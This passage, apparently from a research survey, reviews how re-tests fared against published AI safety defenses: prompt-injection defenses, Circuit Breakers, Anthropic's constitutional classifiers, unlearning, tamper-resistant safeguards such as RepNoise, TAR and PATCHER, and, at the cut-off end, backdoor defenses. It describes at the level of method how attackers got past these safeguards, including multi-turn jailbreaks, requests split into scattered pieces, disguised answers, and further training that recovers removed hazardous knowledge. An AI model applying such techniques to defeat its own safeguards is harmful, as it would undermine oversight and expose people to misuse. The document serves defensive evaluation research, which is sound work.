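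Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense. On an agent built on Vicuna-7B, ordinary injections succeeded in 56% of cases without a defense. Retraining lowered this to 12%, but the adaptive attack raised it again. The agent built on Llama 3 8B looked much safer, since ordinary injections succeeded in only 9% of cases even without a defense. But adaptive attacks still succeeded more than half the time, so the agent had looked safe mostly because the ordinary injections were weak.

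One of the detectors was a Protect AI model, apparently the same product that Nasr and colleagues tested later. It caught 61% of the ordinary injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. Two teams with quite different attacks and levels of access got past it, which is better evidence that it is vulnerable than either result alone.

Both models were small and already old, and few real attackers have full access to the agent they attack. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how much each defense interfered with normal work, so their results can't show which defense is best to use.

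### Circuit Breakers, 2024 to 2025

Circuit Breakers has an unusually full record of later tests, and their results vary widely. Zou and colleagues presented it in June 2024 as a way out of the cycle of patching one attack and then meeting the next. It acts while the model is writing its answer, after a jailbreak has got past the refusal. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they reasoned that these numbers would look similar whenever the model was writing something harmful, whatever trick had led to it. If training could scramble those numbers, the answer would turn into a refusal or nonsense.

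The training minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

a · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + b · ‖h − h₀‖

h₀ is the original model's internal state on a piece of text, and h is the retrained model's state on the same text. The first term is the cosine of the angle between the two states on harmful text, and it falls to zero once they are at right angles. The second term is the distance between the states on harmless text, so it preserves the model's normal behavior. During training, the weight a falls to half its starting value while b rises from zero to that same value.

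On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate across nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%, but the model wrongly refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. The attack tests were more demanding than most and included attacks that manipulate the model's internals. Zou and colleagues described the method as robust to unseen attacks, but noted in their conclusion that they had focused on single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and gets one answer.

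The first critique came a month later, in Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024). It re-examined an attack that directly changes the numbers into which the model converts its input, without having to find words that produce them. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of 9.6% for this attack on Llama and 15.7% on another model, Mistral 7B. Schwinn and Geisler suspected that these rates were low because the attack was poorly set up, since such an attacker has almost unlimited freedom. With a different optimization method and a better starting point, the success rate rose to 51.7% on Llama and 57.2% on Mistral. It reached 100% on both when they also generated 20 answers per request during the attack and counted a success if any answer was harmful.

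The last step partly changes what "success" means, because it gives the attack 20 chances instead of one. Someone typing into a chatbot also couldn't use the attack, and it worked equally well on three models without Circuit Breakers. Zou and colleagues had called this threat model unrealistically strong. The critique refuted one specific result, which they had offered as a stand-in for the worst case. They had released their code and models, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for helping with the re-evaluation.

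*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) gave attackers much less access to the model but longer conversations with it. Experienced testers chatted with the protected model as an ordinary user would. Up to three people spent 30 minutes each on each of 240 harmful requests, and a human reviewer and an automated judge both had to approve a success. The testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests. Six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%, counting a request if any of the six worked.

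Zou and colleagues also built a stronger model called Cygnet, which combines Circuit Breakers with related methods, and reported a 0% success rate for nearly every attack on it. The human testers had a 70.4% success rate. Li and colleagues advise against comparing these figures directly because the two tests may have used different standing instructions. Cygnet did better than plain Circuit Breakers against automated attacks but worse against people.

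More than 90% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, and Zou and colleagues had not claimed to defend against multi-turn attacks. Strictly speaking, the human test didn't disprove their claim, but it showed that the claim left out the way people normally use chatbots. Plain Circuit Breakers was also the most resistant of the four defenses that Li and colleagues tested on these requests. Attacks on two of the others succeeded 75.4% and 87.9% of the time. Some testers found Circuit Breakers exasperating, and one complained that a question about what doctors do could end in gibberish as soon as the answer mentioned disease.

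Circuit Breakers did better in later automated tests. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (October 2024) describes a program that produces nonsense strings to add to a request. With 200 tries per request, the program got past Circuit Breakers on 10 of 520 requests, or about 2%. This test used a version of Circuit Breakers that the program's developers had trained themselves from the published code. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) examined attacks that abuse the restrictions a developer can put on the format of a model's output. It found Circuit Breakers useful against such attacks alone, but not when the attacker combined them with an ordinary jailbreak.

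In October 2025, the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on the same harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had used. The attack wrote ordinary text and, as far as the description shows, needed no long conversation, so it falls within the original threat model. It became accurate to call the defense broken only then, sixteen months after publication. Before that, a reader could have found success rates of 2%, 8%, 52% and 100% for the same defense, each apparently correct for the attacker tested.

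Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to training on a fixed set of attacks, unlike the adversarial training that worked for image models. This explanation fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign better than Circuit Breakers, which Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers so that it wouldn't depend on particular attacks. *AmpleGCG-Plus* suggests more specifically that unfamiliar inputs may put the model into internal states unlike any in the training examples, and so fail to trigger the disruption.

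### Separating plans from untrusted text

Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" prompt-injection defenses, such as CaMeL, because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of their scenarios. In these designs, the system decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks for a summary of today's emails, the plan is to open the emails and write a summary. An email containing the instruction "forward everything to this address" can't add a step to the fixed plan.

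StruQ also tries to separate commands from data, but it depends on the model having learned to treat them differently, and the attack on it succeeded in every case tested. A fixed plan avoids that dependence, which makes it closer to how engineers deal with SQL injection.

These designs suit a limited set of tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful overall, because the system can't plan for a request like "do whatever my manager's email asks" until it reads the email. A fixed plan also wouldn't help the recruiter whose model reads a CV with hidden praise in it. The model would follow its plan to read and score the CV, but the hidden praise could still make the score wrong.

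Nasr and colleagues suggest testing designs like CaMeL on tasks where the plan depends partly on the data. Five of them co-wrote the CaMeL paper, so they know the design well but aren't neutral about it. Their overall result also looks bleaker because the twelve defenses they tested don't include this type, which is the most likely to withstand their attacks.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

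The best evidence that jailbreak defenses are improving is the increased effort needed to break them. AISI reports a 40-fold increase, based on two tests involving biological misuse. On the first system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The second required over 7 hours of expert work and a new universal jailbreak. Both jailbreaks worked well, and AISI says its universal jailbreaks extract answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

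The 10-minute time was partly due to earlier published work, since reusing a jailbreak takes far less time than inventing one. The comparison also covers only two systems, so it shows that a company can make a jailbreak much harder to find, but not how fast the whole industry is improving.

Progress has been very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) says that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can switch off any separate filter.

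In a public attack contest, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI thinks that the money and effort a company puts into its safeguards matter most. It attributes the improvement in defenses against biological misuse to a combination of better safety training, programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and quick fixes when someone finds a universal jailbreak.

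### Anthropic's classifiers

The monitoring programs that AISI mentions include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples of allowed and forbidden conversations. They focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked their own company's earlier version before proposing a new one. The earlier version used one filter for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. Attackers got past both by splitting a request into scattered pieces, or by having the model answer in disguised language that looked innocent without the question.

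Anthropic first repaired the defense with a single filter that checks the question and answer together. This took about 50% more compute, so Anthropic built a lighter two-stage version, in which a small filter checks everything and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. It then paid outsiders to attack the original system and both replacements. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that gets such answers to all eight.

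| System | Attack messages | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the separate filters had 2.2 times as many vulnerabilities per message as the single filter, but this is weak evidence because the counts are small. If the single filter had been no better, the expected number would be about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 messages, with about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The five vulnerabilities found in the two-stage system are somewhat stronger evidence. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed for the two-stage test.

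The zero in the last row covers only the paid program, whose participants sent hundreds of thousands of messages without finding a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. A few experts outside the program, who were more skilled or better equipped, found several with automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final version adds probes, which read the model's internal activity as it writes. A probe is a very simple classifier:

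p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers describing the model's internal state, w and b are learned during training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the conversation is harmful. The model already calculates h, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over a run of consecutive words, so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged as harmful. Zou and colleagues tried similar probes in 2024 and found them promising, but only against attackers who didn't know about them.

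Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version. Those hours are a total across many people, so they aren't comparable to AISI's 7 hours for one expert task. The two-stage system had also passed the same kind of test before other experts broke it, so the result shows little more than that the final version has held so far.

The new version is safer even though it flagged less ordinary traffic, 0.05% compared with 0.38% for the first generation. It also cost 40 times less to run than the single filter. By contrast, the filters tested on an office assistant halved its usefulness. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a nerve agent, while office emails are full of legitimate instructions.

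### Claude Fable 5

Harmful requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones in computer security, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers intended to block dangerous uses of the model's hacking abilities. Someone soon claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

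In a second report, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of the report, it put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. The company sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon method reached only this margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding work. Access returned on July 1.

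Whether the Amazon report broke the defense depends on what Anthropic had claimed. The report refuted a claim that Fable 5 would block every request its classifiers were set to block, but not a claim that it wouldn't give attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. The second claim is more important, but also more convenient for the company. After restoring the model, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers are and aren't meant to stop. Critics can now test the defense against that list, though ideally they would have had it before the dispute.

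The same post proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks in computer security, from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, even if it completely defeats the filter. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall as other models catch up, even if the defense hasn't improved.

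As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it expected people to find at least some narrower ones. It also says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

Good results for one model don't necessarily carry over to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* tested three Anthropic models against the same two kinds of automated attack. Attempts succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5, 5.76% on the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. The largest change was in the attack that took the least effort, a single persuasive message with no retries, which worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

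The unevenness AISI described persisted in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a developer's own results from a persistent automated attacker. Single attempts rarely worked in any field. The attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios involving hacking, influence operations, prompt injection and other harmful content, but in fewer than half of those involving biology and chemistry.

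## Do unlearning and tamper-resistant safeguards last?

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that even a successful jailbreak can't extract it, whereas jailbreak defenses leave the knowledge in place and try to stop the model from revealing it. Researchers mostly test both unlearning and tamper-resistant safeguards by training the model a little more and checking whether harmful capabilities return.

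### How unlearning works

Developers start with two collections of text: a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. Many methods then adjust the model's weights to minimize

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives this general form. The second term measures how much the model's performance on the retain set has worsened, and λ sets that term's weight. The first term differs between methods. Gradient ascent reverses normal training, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalizes the model for favoring the forget set's answers. Some other methods train the model to reply "I don't know." Others, such as RMU, push the model's internal activations on dangerous text toward random values.

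Ideally, an unlearned model behaves like one that was never trained on the forget set. Training such a model for comparison costs too much at full scale, so researchers often use small artificial cases. In the TOFU benchmark, a model is trained on facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of those authors. Since nobody else has written about them, researchers can also train a reference model without the forgotten ones. For hazardous knowledge, researchers usually use WMDP, a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and computer security, where guessing scores about 25%.

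All these tests look at what the model says, and a model can stop saying something it still represents internally. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* A language model turns the text so far into an internal, or hidden, state h. Its final layer gives each word a score, z = Wh + b, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that some change to the hidden state raises every word's score by the same amount c. The probability of word i is then

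e^(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

because e^c cancels. The hidden state could therefore record a forbidden fact in a way that has no effect on the model's answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a more general version. How much the answers reveal depends on the final layer, while how much the hidden state retains depends on the layers before it, so unlearning can reduce the first to zero and leave the second untouched. The proof shows only that this can happen. Whether it does happen is a question for experiments.

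### The critiques of 2024

Four studies from 2024 introduced or popularized most of the checks researchers now use. According to *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Lynch and colleagues compared eight ways of evaluating unlearning and found that the internal representations of unlearned models still resembled those of the originals. Łucki and colleagues, and separately Deeb and Roger, recovered "forgotten" knowledge with a small amount of further training.

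Zhang and colleagues used quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. People normally do this to make a model cheaper to run. According to *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), quantization can undo unlearning because unlearning changes the weights so little. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, rounding to one decimal place erases the change because both values become 0.5.

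Two other checks are now common. One is to sample many answers to the same question, since a model that usually avoids a fact may still state it occasionally. The other is to train a probe, like those in Anthropic's classifiers, to read the fact from the model's hidden states. Any user can sample answers or rephrase a question, but quantization and probing require the weights, and further training requires either the weights or a company that offers training as a service. If a probe can still find the fact, that therefore matters much more for a model that anyone can download than for one available only through a chat window.

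### Asking differently, asking often and looking inside

Chen and colleagues tested six unlearning methods with several kinds of prompt, plus a technique that alters the model's internal activity while it answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer's wording it reproduced. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B scored 0.794 on questions about ten famous people. After training to refuse questions about 30 people, including those ten, it scored 0.456. Adding an instruction to play a completely obedient assistant raised the score to 0.805, so the refusal training had left the knowledge intact.

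The same instruction failed on the model unlearned with gradient ascent, lowering its score from 0.274 to 0.157, but altering the model's internal activity raised the score to 0.538. An auditor who used only the instruction would have missed knowledge the model retained. Some of the NPO models scored about 0.87 on ordinary questions, higher than before unlearning, so those questions were enough to show that unlearning had failed.

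The prompts recovered much less about TOFU's invented authors. One NPO model scored 0.264 on ordinary questions and at most 0.304 under any of the audits, compared with 0.732 before unlearning. This may be because the model had learned about these authors only briefly, whereas real celebrities appear throughout its training data.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found a larger effect from repeated sampling. On questions about news articles, unlearning with NPO lowered a model's score from 63.7 to 41.3 out of 100. On a measure that takes 64 sampled answers into account, the score fell only from 96.4 to 90.9. The 64-answer scores probably overstate what the model remembers, because a model can guess an answer such as a year by luck in 64 tries, and the researchers report no score for a model that never saw the articles.

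Reisizadeh and colleagues also probed the models' hidden states. When asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the NPO model answered 2004, but a probe attached to one of its later layers produced the correct answer, 2005. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest, to make sure it wasn't simply repeating answers it had learned. This split may not fully rule that out, because one of the test sets has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so some questions could reveal the answers to others.

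The probes also changed the ranking of methods. RMU looked better than NPO on the standard WMDP biology quiz, with 31.2% of answers correct compared with 42.5%. But RMU leaked substantially more than NPO when the probe wrote out answers in words.

### Relearning

Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row on Yi-6B, a small open model, then briefly retrained it on the forgotten text. They varied how strongly each request changed the weights. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

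| Strength of unlearning | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after retraining | Retain set after unlearning | Retain set after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| Medium | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Strong | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

After unlearning, all three models seemed ruined. Two recovered fully, and the third never recovered anything, including the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Xu and colleagues could tell them apart beforehand by measuring how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original. The distance averaged about 10 and 12 for the two that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't. Prompts, quantization and worked examples failed to revive models in the first two rows of the table, so a model can pass several of the usual checks and still fail this one.

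The paper reports one case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without general collapse, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining raised it only to 46.9%. But that retraining used half of the retain set and none of the forgotten text, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by almost ten points, so the method harmed some of the performance it was meant to preserve.

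Retraining a model on forgotten text is a flawed test of unlearning, because the model may simply be learning the text again. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the forgotten authors and asking about others. They also gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen those authors, and subtracted its gains from the results.

Their main study, from August 2026, covers 398 publicly released models produced by eight unlearning methods on TOFU. For each question, they checked whether part of the forgotten author's name was among the ten words that a model's middle and later layers pointed to most strongly, counting only questions where the model didn't say the name. They turned the share of such questions, A, into a score:

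(A_unlearned − A_never learned) / (A_original − A_never learned)

A score of 0 means the name turns up no more often in the unlearned model than in a model that never learned it, and 1 means unlearning made no difference. For example, if the name turns up on 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in the model that never learned it and 45% in the unlearned one, the score is (45 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.7.

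The median score was 0.69. 85% of the models showed more access to the names than the model that never learned them, and for 73% the difference was statistically significant. Models trained to say "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, which is consistent with how easily Chen and colleagues got around such refusals. NPO did best, with a median of 0.00. The collection includes many settings of each method, and some of those models fail even the ordinary tests, so the 85% isn't a failure rate for unlearning methods.

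Models with higher scores also needed less retraining to recover the knowledge, with a rank correlation of −0.70 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The score correlated more weakly with how much knowledge returned, at 0.35, and at only 0.18 among models that had passed the standard forgetting test, which are the ones people would most want to check. It barely predicted which individual facts would return.

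Some models did forget, as far as this attack could show. Song and colleagues used a separate measure, based on swapping internal activity between models, to distinguish deep from shallow deletion. With a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, the attack recovered 2.5% of the tested facts in the deep cases and 80% in the shallow ones. With RMU, it recovered 0% and 69.5%. Labeling a whole method "broken" or "held" would therefore be wrong for some of the models made with it.

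### Training against the test

Because a high score is a warning sign, Song and colleagues trained models to lower it. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. Training against the score had hidden the names from that particular test. Defensive distillation had similarly hidden the gradients that attackers relied on, but Song and colleagues expected trouble and checked for it.

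Reisizadeh and colleagues had more success with PARS, a method that keeps retraining its probes while the model learns to defeat them, so the model can't adapt to one fixed test. On news articles, PARS scored 26.8 for reproducing forgotten text after the model was retrained, compared with 41.3 for a rival method designed to resist relearning. On TOFU, PARS did no better after retraining than plain NPO, with both at 20.4.

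The PARS paper's written claims are stronger than its results. It says PARS reduced the reproduction of forgotten text by 61% and recall of facts by 19% compared with the rival method, but its listed scores give reductions of 35% and 10%. It also claims "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, where the listed leakage score fell from 26.7 to 13.0.

### RepNoise and TAR

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to stop a more determined attacker, who has the model's weights and wants to recover the removed knowledge. Two of the best-known are RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful questions toward random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR first applies unlearning, then repeatedly simulates attackers who retrain the model and adjusts the weights to resist them. Its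 developers tested it against 28 "adversaries" and claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of further training.

Qi, Wei and colleagues from Princeton and Google, including Carlini and Nasr, re-tested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They used the developers' released models and mostly stayed within the original threat models, changing one detail of the attack at a time. For TAR, they measured accuracy on the biology part of WMDP.

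| What changed | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of training examples, five runs | In two of three settings, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | Each of three attacks reached over 60% accuracy at least once (originally two had failed and one had reached about 45%) |
| Standard training software instead of the developers' own | As harmful as the undefended model | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
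| Gentler start and gradual slowdown of training | – | Accuracy largely recovered every time |
| Harmless training data | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Ordinary biology texts largely restored accuracy |

The original measurements were accurate. RepNoise's developers had turned off shuffling of the training examples, so their test gave the same result every time, and Qi and colleagues reproduced it exactly when they also turned shuffling off. TAR's reported figures fell within the range of the new runs. The mistake was to treat one run as typical. Even an average over five runs would understate the risk, because an attacker who has the weights can train five copies and keep the most harmful one.

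In the attacks that TAR resisted, the first training steps were so large that they seem to have damaged the model, which then couldn't recover the knowledge. The gentler schedule succeeded by starting with smaller steps, which avoid this damage. As with the unstable gradients in the image defenses, the earlier attacks failed for a numerical reason, and the weakness was still there.

The results with harmless data are even stronger evidence that the knowledge wasn't removed. Ordinary biology texts shouldn't teach a model about weapons, so if training on them restores that knowledge, the model must still have had it. With TAR's first released version, Qi and colleagues raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45% without any retraining, by putting the quiz questions into a normal chat format and reading the full answers.

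Most of the results are for a newer version of TAR, tested at its developers' request. This version no longer had the chat-format problem, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. The developers of both methods had already reported some of the weaknesses themselves. The TAR paper showed, without stressing it, that the method was largely broken by a kind of training that takes less compute because it adds a small set of new weights and leaves the rest unchanged. RepNoise's developers had warned that training with larger steps could defeat their method.

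Qi and colleagues also object to how TAR's results were summarized. Of the 28 adversaries, 20 used the same approach on the same biology data with different settings, so a good average is weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. They say a claim about a safeguard should ideally resemble the rating of a safe, which might certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Both RepNoise and TAR count as broken under their developers' stated threat models. Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may still require more effort from attackers in some cases, and that later versions could do better.

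### Two strategies behind fifteen defenses

Developers have proposed many more safeguards of this kind. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen in *One Step to the Side* and sorted them into two strategies. "Anchoring" tries to make harmful training get nowhere. "Self-destruction" lets the training succeed but makes the model useless for everything else. The fifteen put these strategies into practice through four loss templates, or general formulas for what the defender's training rewards:

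- The first rewards a model for staying safe when someone nudges its weights or internal activity slightly in the worst direction. Vaccine and VAA work this way.
- The second scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful text, as RepNoise does.
- The third simulates an attack and penalizes a bad outcome. TAR, Booster and CTRAP use it.
- The fourth ties harmful learning directly to damage elsewhere, so that getting better at harmful answers means getting worse at ordinary ones. SEAM and SDD use it.

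The third template shows how one formula can serve both strategies:

L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

Here θ is the set of weights the developer plans to release, and θ′ is a copy of θ that has been trained on harmful examples, as an attacker would do. R is a penalty that depends on how the attacked copy behaves. L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Booster's penalty is large if the simulated attack made the copy better at harmful answers, so training favors weights where an attacker's first step achieves little. CTRAP's penalty is small if the attacked copy responds to ordinary conversation with a fixed error message, so training favors weights that an attack will ruin.

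Booster and CTRAP simulate a single step of an attacker's training, and TAR simulates a longer run. The protection depends on how well the simulation matches the real attack, but after release an attacker can train for longer than any of these methods simulated.

### Seventy-two attacks on six defenses

Zloczower and colleagues then attacked six of the fifteen: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a smoothness-based unlearning method. They applied each to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and ran the same harmful training at three intensities, for 72 runs in total. At 21 points in each run, they gave the model 1,000 harmful requests. An automated judge scored the usefulness of the answers from 0 to 1, and they measured general ability with 600 ordinary questions.

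Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs, by 0.022 to 0.520, with an average increase of 0.372. In most runs, it began to rise at about the same point as in undefended models. On Llama 3.1 at the highest intensity, the defenses made almost no difference by the end of training. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

Self-destruction didn't work very well either. CTRAP is supposed to wreck an attacked model, but on the Zephyr model at the highest intensity, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. The attacker would end up with a compliant model that had lost a little general ability. With Vaccine on Llama 2, accuracy on ordinary questions even rose during the attack.

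The exception was VAA on Zephyr. VAA runs a trial attack to find which safety training examples a model forgets most easily, then gives those examples extra weight. Harmfulness on Zephyr stayed at or below 0.069 at every attack intensity. But the defense also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions before the attack, from 66.4% to 42.5%. VAA did less well on another model, Qwen3, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241. Qwen3's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 25.5%, about what guessing would give, so the attacker would get a model that was somewhat harmful and of little use.

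These results call for caution, partly because each combination was run only once, which matters given what Qi and colleagues found about random variation. The researchers adapted the smoothness-based method from a different task, and a longer attack might still defeat VAA on Zephyr. They tested none of the defenses that scramble internal activity, and nine of the fifteen remain untested, which limits any failure rate calculated from the survey. If developers claimed only that a defense withstands a short attack, its failure under a long one doesn't refute their claim.

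### A paper that changed its conclusion

*One Step to the Side* originally made a different and bolder claim. Its first two versions had the same abstract and the subtitle "Why Defenses Against Malicious Finetuning Fail Under Adaptive Adversaries". In those versions, Zloczower and colleagues presented an adaptive attack designed to get around both strategies by training for harmful answers and general ability at once. They said it broke every defense they evaluated, and recommended that developers test new defenses against it.

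By the fourth version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues had changed the title and main claim from failure under adaptive adversaries to erosion under continued training. The attack in the 72 runs trains the model only to give harmful answers and isn't tailored to any defense. They now conclude, more mildly, that most current defenses delay harmful training but don't prevent it. They also reclassified two of the fifteen defenses, moving AntiDote to the first template and Antibody entirely to the third.

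They give no reason for the revision. The adaptive attack may have failed, but authors also rewrite papers to answer reviewers or to focus on their best-supported result. According to the earlier version, a clever attacker can defeat these defenses. The later one shows that a patient attacker usually can, without any cleverness. Anyone citing the paper therefore needs to specify the version, which also makes it harder to track failed defenses through citations.

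The revision matters especially for VAA on Zephyr. VAA withstood a long attack there, but the attack wasn't designed with VAA in mind, so the result is closer to passing a static test than to surviving an adaptive attacker.

### PATCHER

A newer defense tries to fix the mismatch between short simulated attacks and long real ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from June, introduces PATCHER, a form of adversarial training, the approach that had held up best for image classifiers. The computer first attacks a copy of the model for several hundred steps and records the total change in its weights, δ. It then trains the model to minimize

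α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the error on safe answers. The second term teaches the model to be safe as released, and the first teaches it to stay safe after someone has added δ to its weights. After about a thousand steps, the computer runs a new attack and starts again.

Simulating a long attack before every training step would take far too much computation, so PATCHER's main trick is to reuse each δ many times. PATCHER shows that, under certain assumptions, the error in the training signal grows with the difference in length between the simulated and real attacks, while reusing δ adds comparatively little error. The experiments partly support this. Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection and 300 steps gave much more, but the gains shrank after that. PATCHER took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long when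 the attack and defense ran in parallel.

The main tests used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how often it answered harmful requests from a standard set after an attacker trained it on each of three datasets. The simulated attacks had used other examples from the first dataset.

| Defense | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
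| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER helped a lot against the kind of data it had trained on and only slightly against the third dataset. Vaccine and TAR did worse than ordinary safety training. That supports the earlier doubts about them, but developers of a new defense have little incentive to tune competing defenses well. The TAR paper had also reported only marginal benefits for refusing harmful requests, as opposed to unlearning.

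The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on the judge. In the first column, PATCHER cuts the success rate by about two-thirds compared with ordinary safety training. When four other language models judged the same experiment, the success rate was 19.5% to 31.1% with ordinary safety training and 14.0% to 21.9% with PATCHER, a cut of just under a third. PATCHER had the lowest rate with every judge. A student who labeled 200 answers by hand found 51 harmful, close to the original judge's 54, so the larger advantage may be more accurate.

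The PATCHER paper also tested its defense against adaptive attacks, which earlier work on tamper resistance had mostly left out. The protection was strongest when the attacker had few training examples and gradually weakened as the number grew. The paper suggests that larger datasets push the weights in more varied directions, some of which the simulated attacks never covered.

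## How have backdoor defenses fared when re-tested?

Published backdoor defenses assume that backdoors have some recognizable feature, and many have failed on backdoors that lack it. They make this assumption because someone looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger or the behavior it sets off, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor.

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. In the usual attack, an attacker slips pictures altered to include a trigger into the training data. The trained classifier then puts any picture with that trigger into a category the attacker chose.

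### Four places to act

A defense can act at four points, and each choice comes with its own assumptions:

- It can filter the training data. The defender must have the data, and the poisoned examples must differ from the clean ones, usually in how a network represents them internally.
- It can inspect the finished model. Many inspection methods assume that the trigger is small, or that tampering leaves recognizable marks in the weights.
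- It can repair the model, by removing some of its neurons or by training it further. Most repair methods need suitable clean data, which the defender may not have, as *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) points out.
- It can screen inputs as they arrive, on the assumption that a trigger makes an input look or behave oddly.

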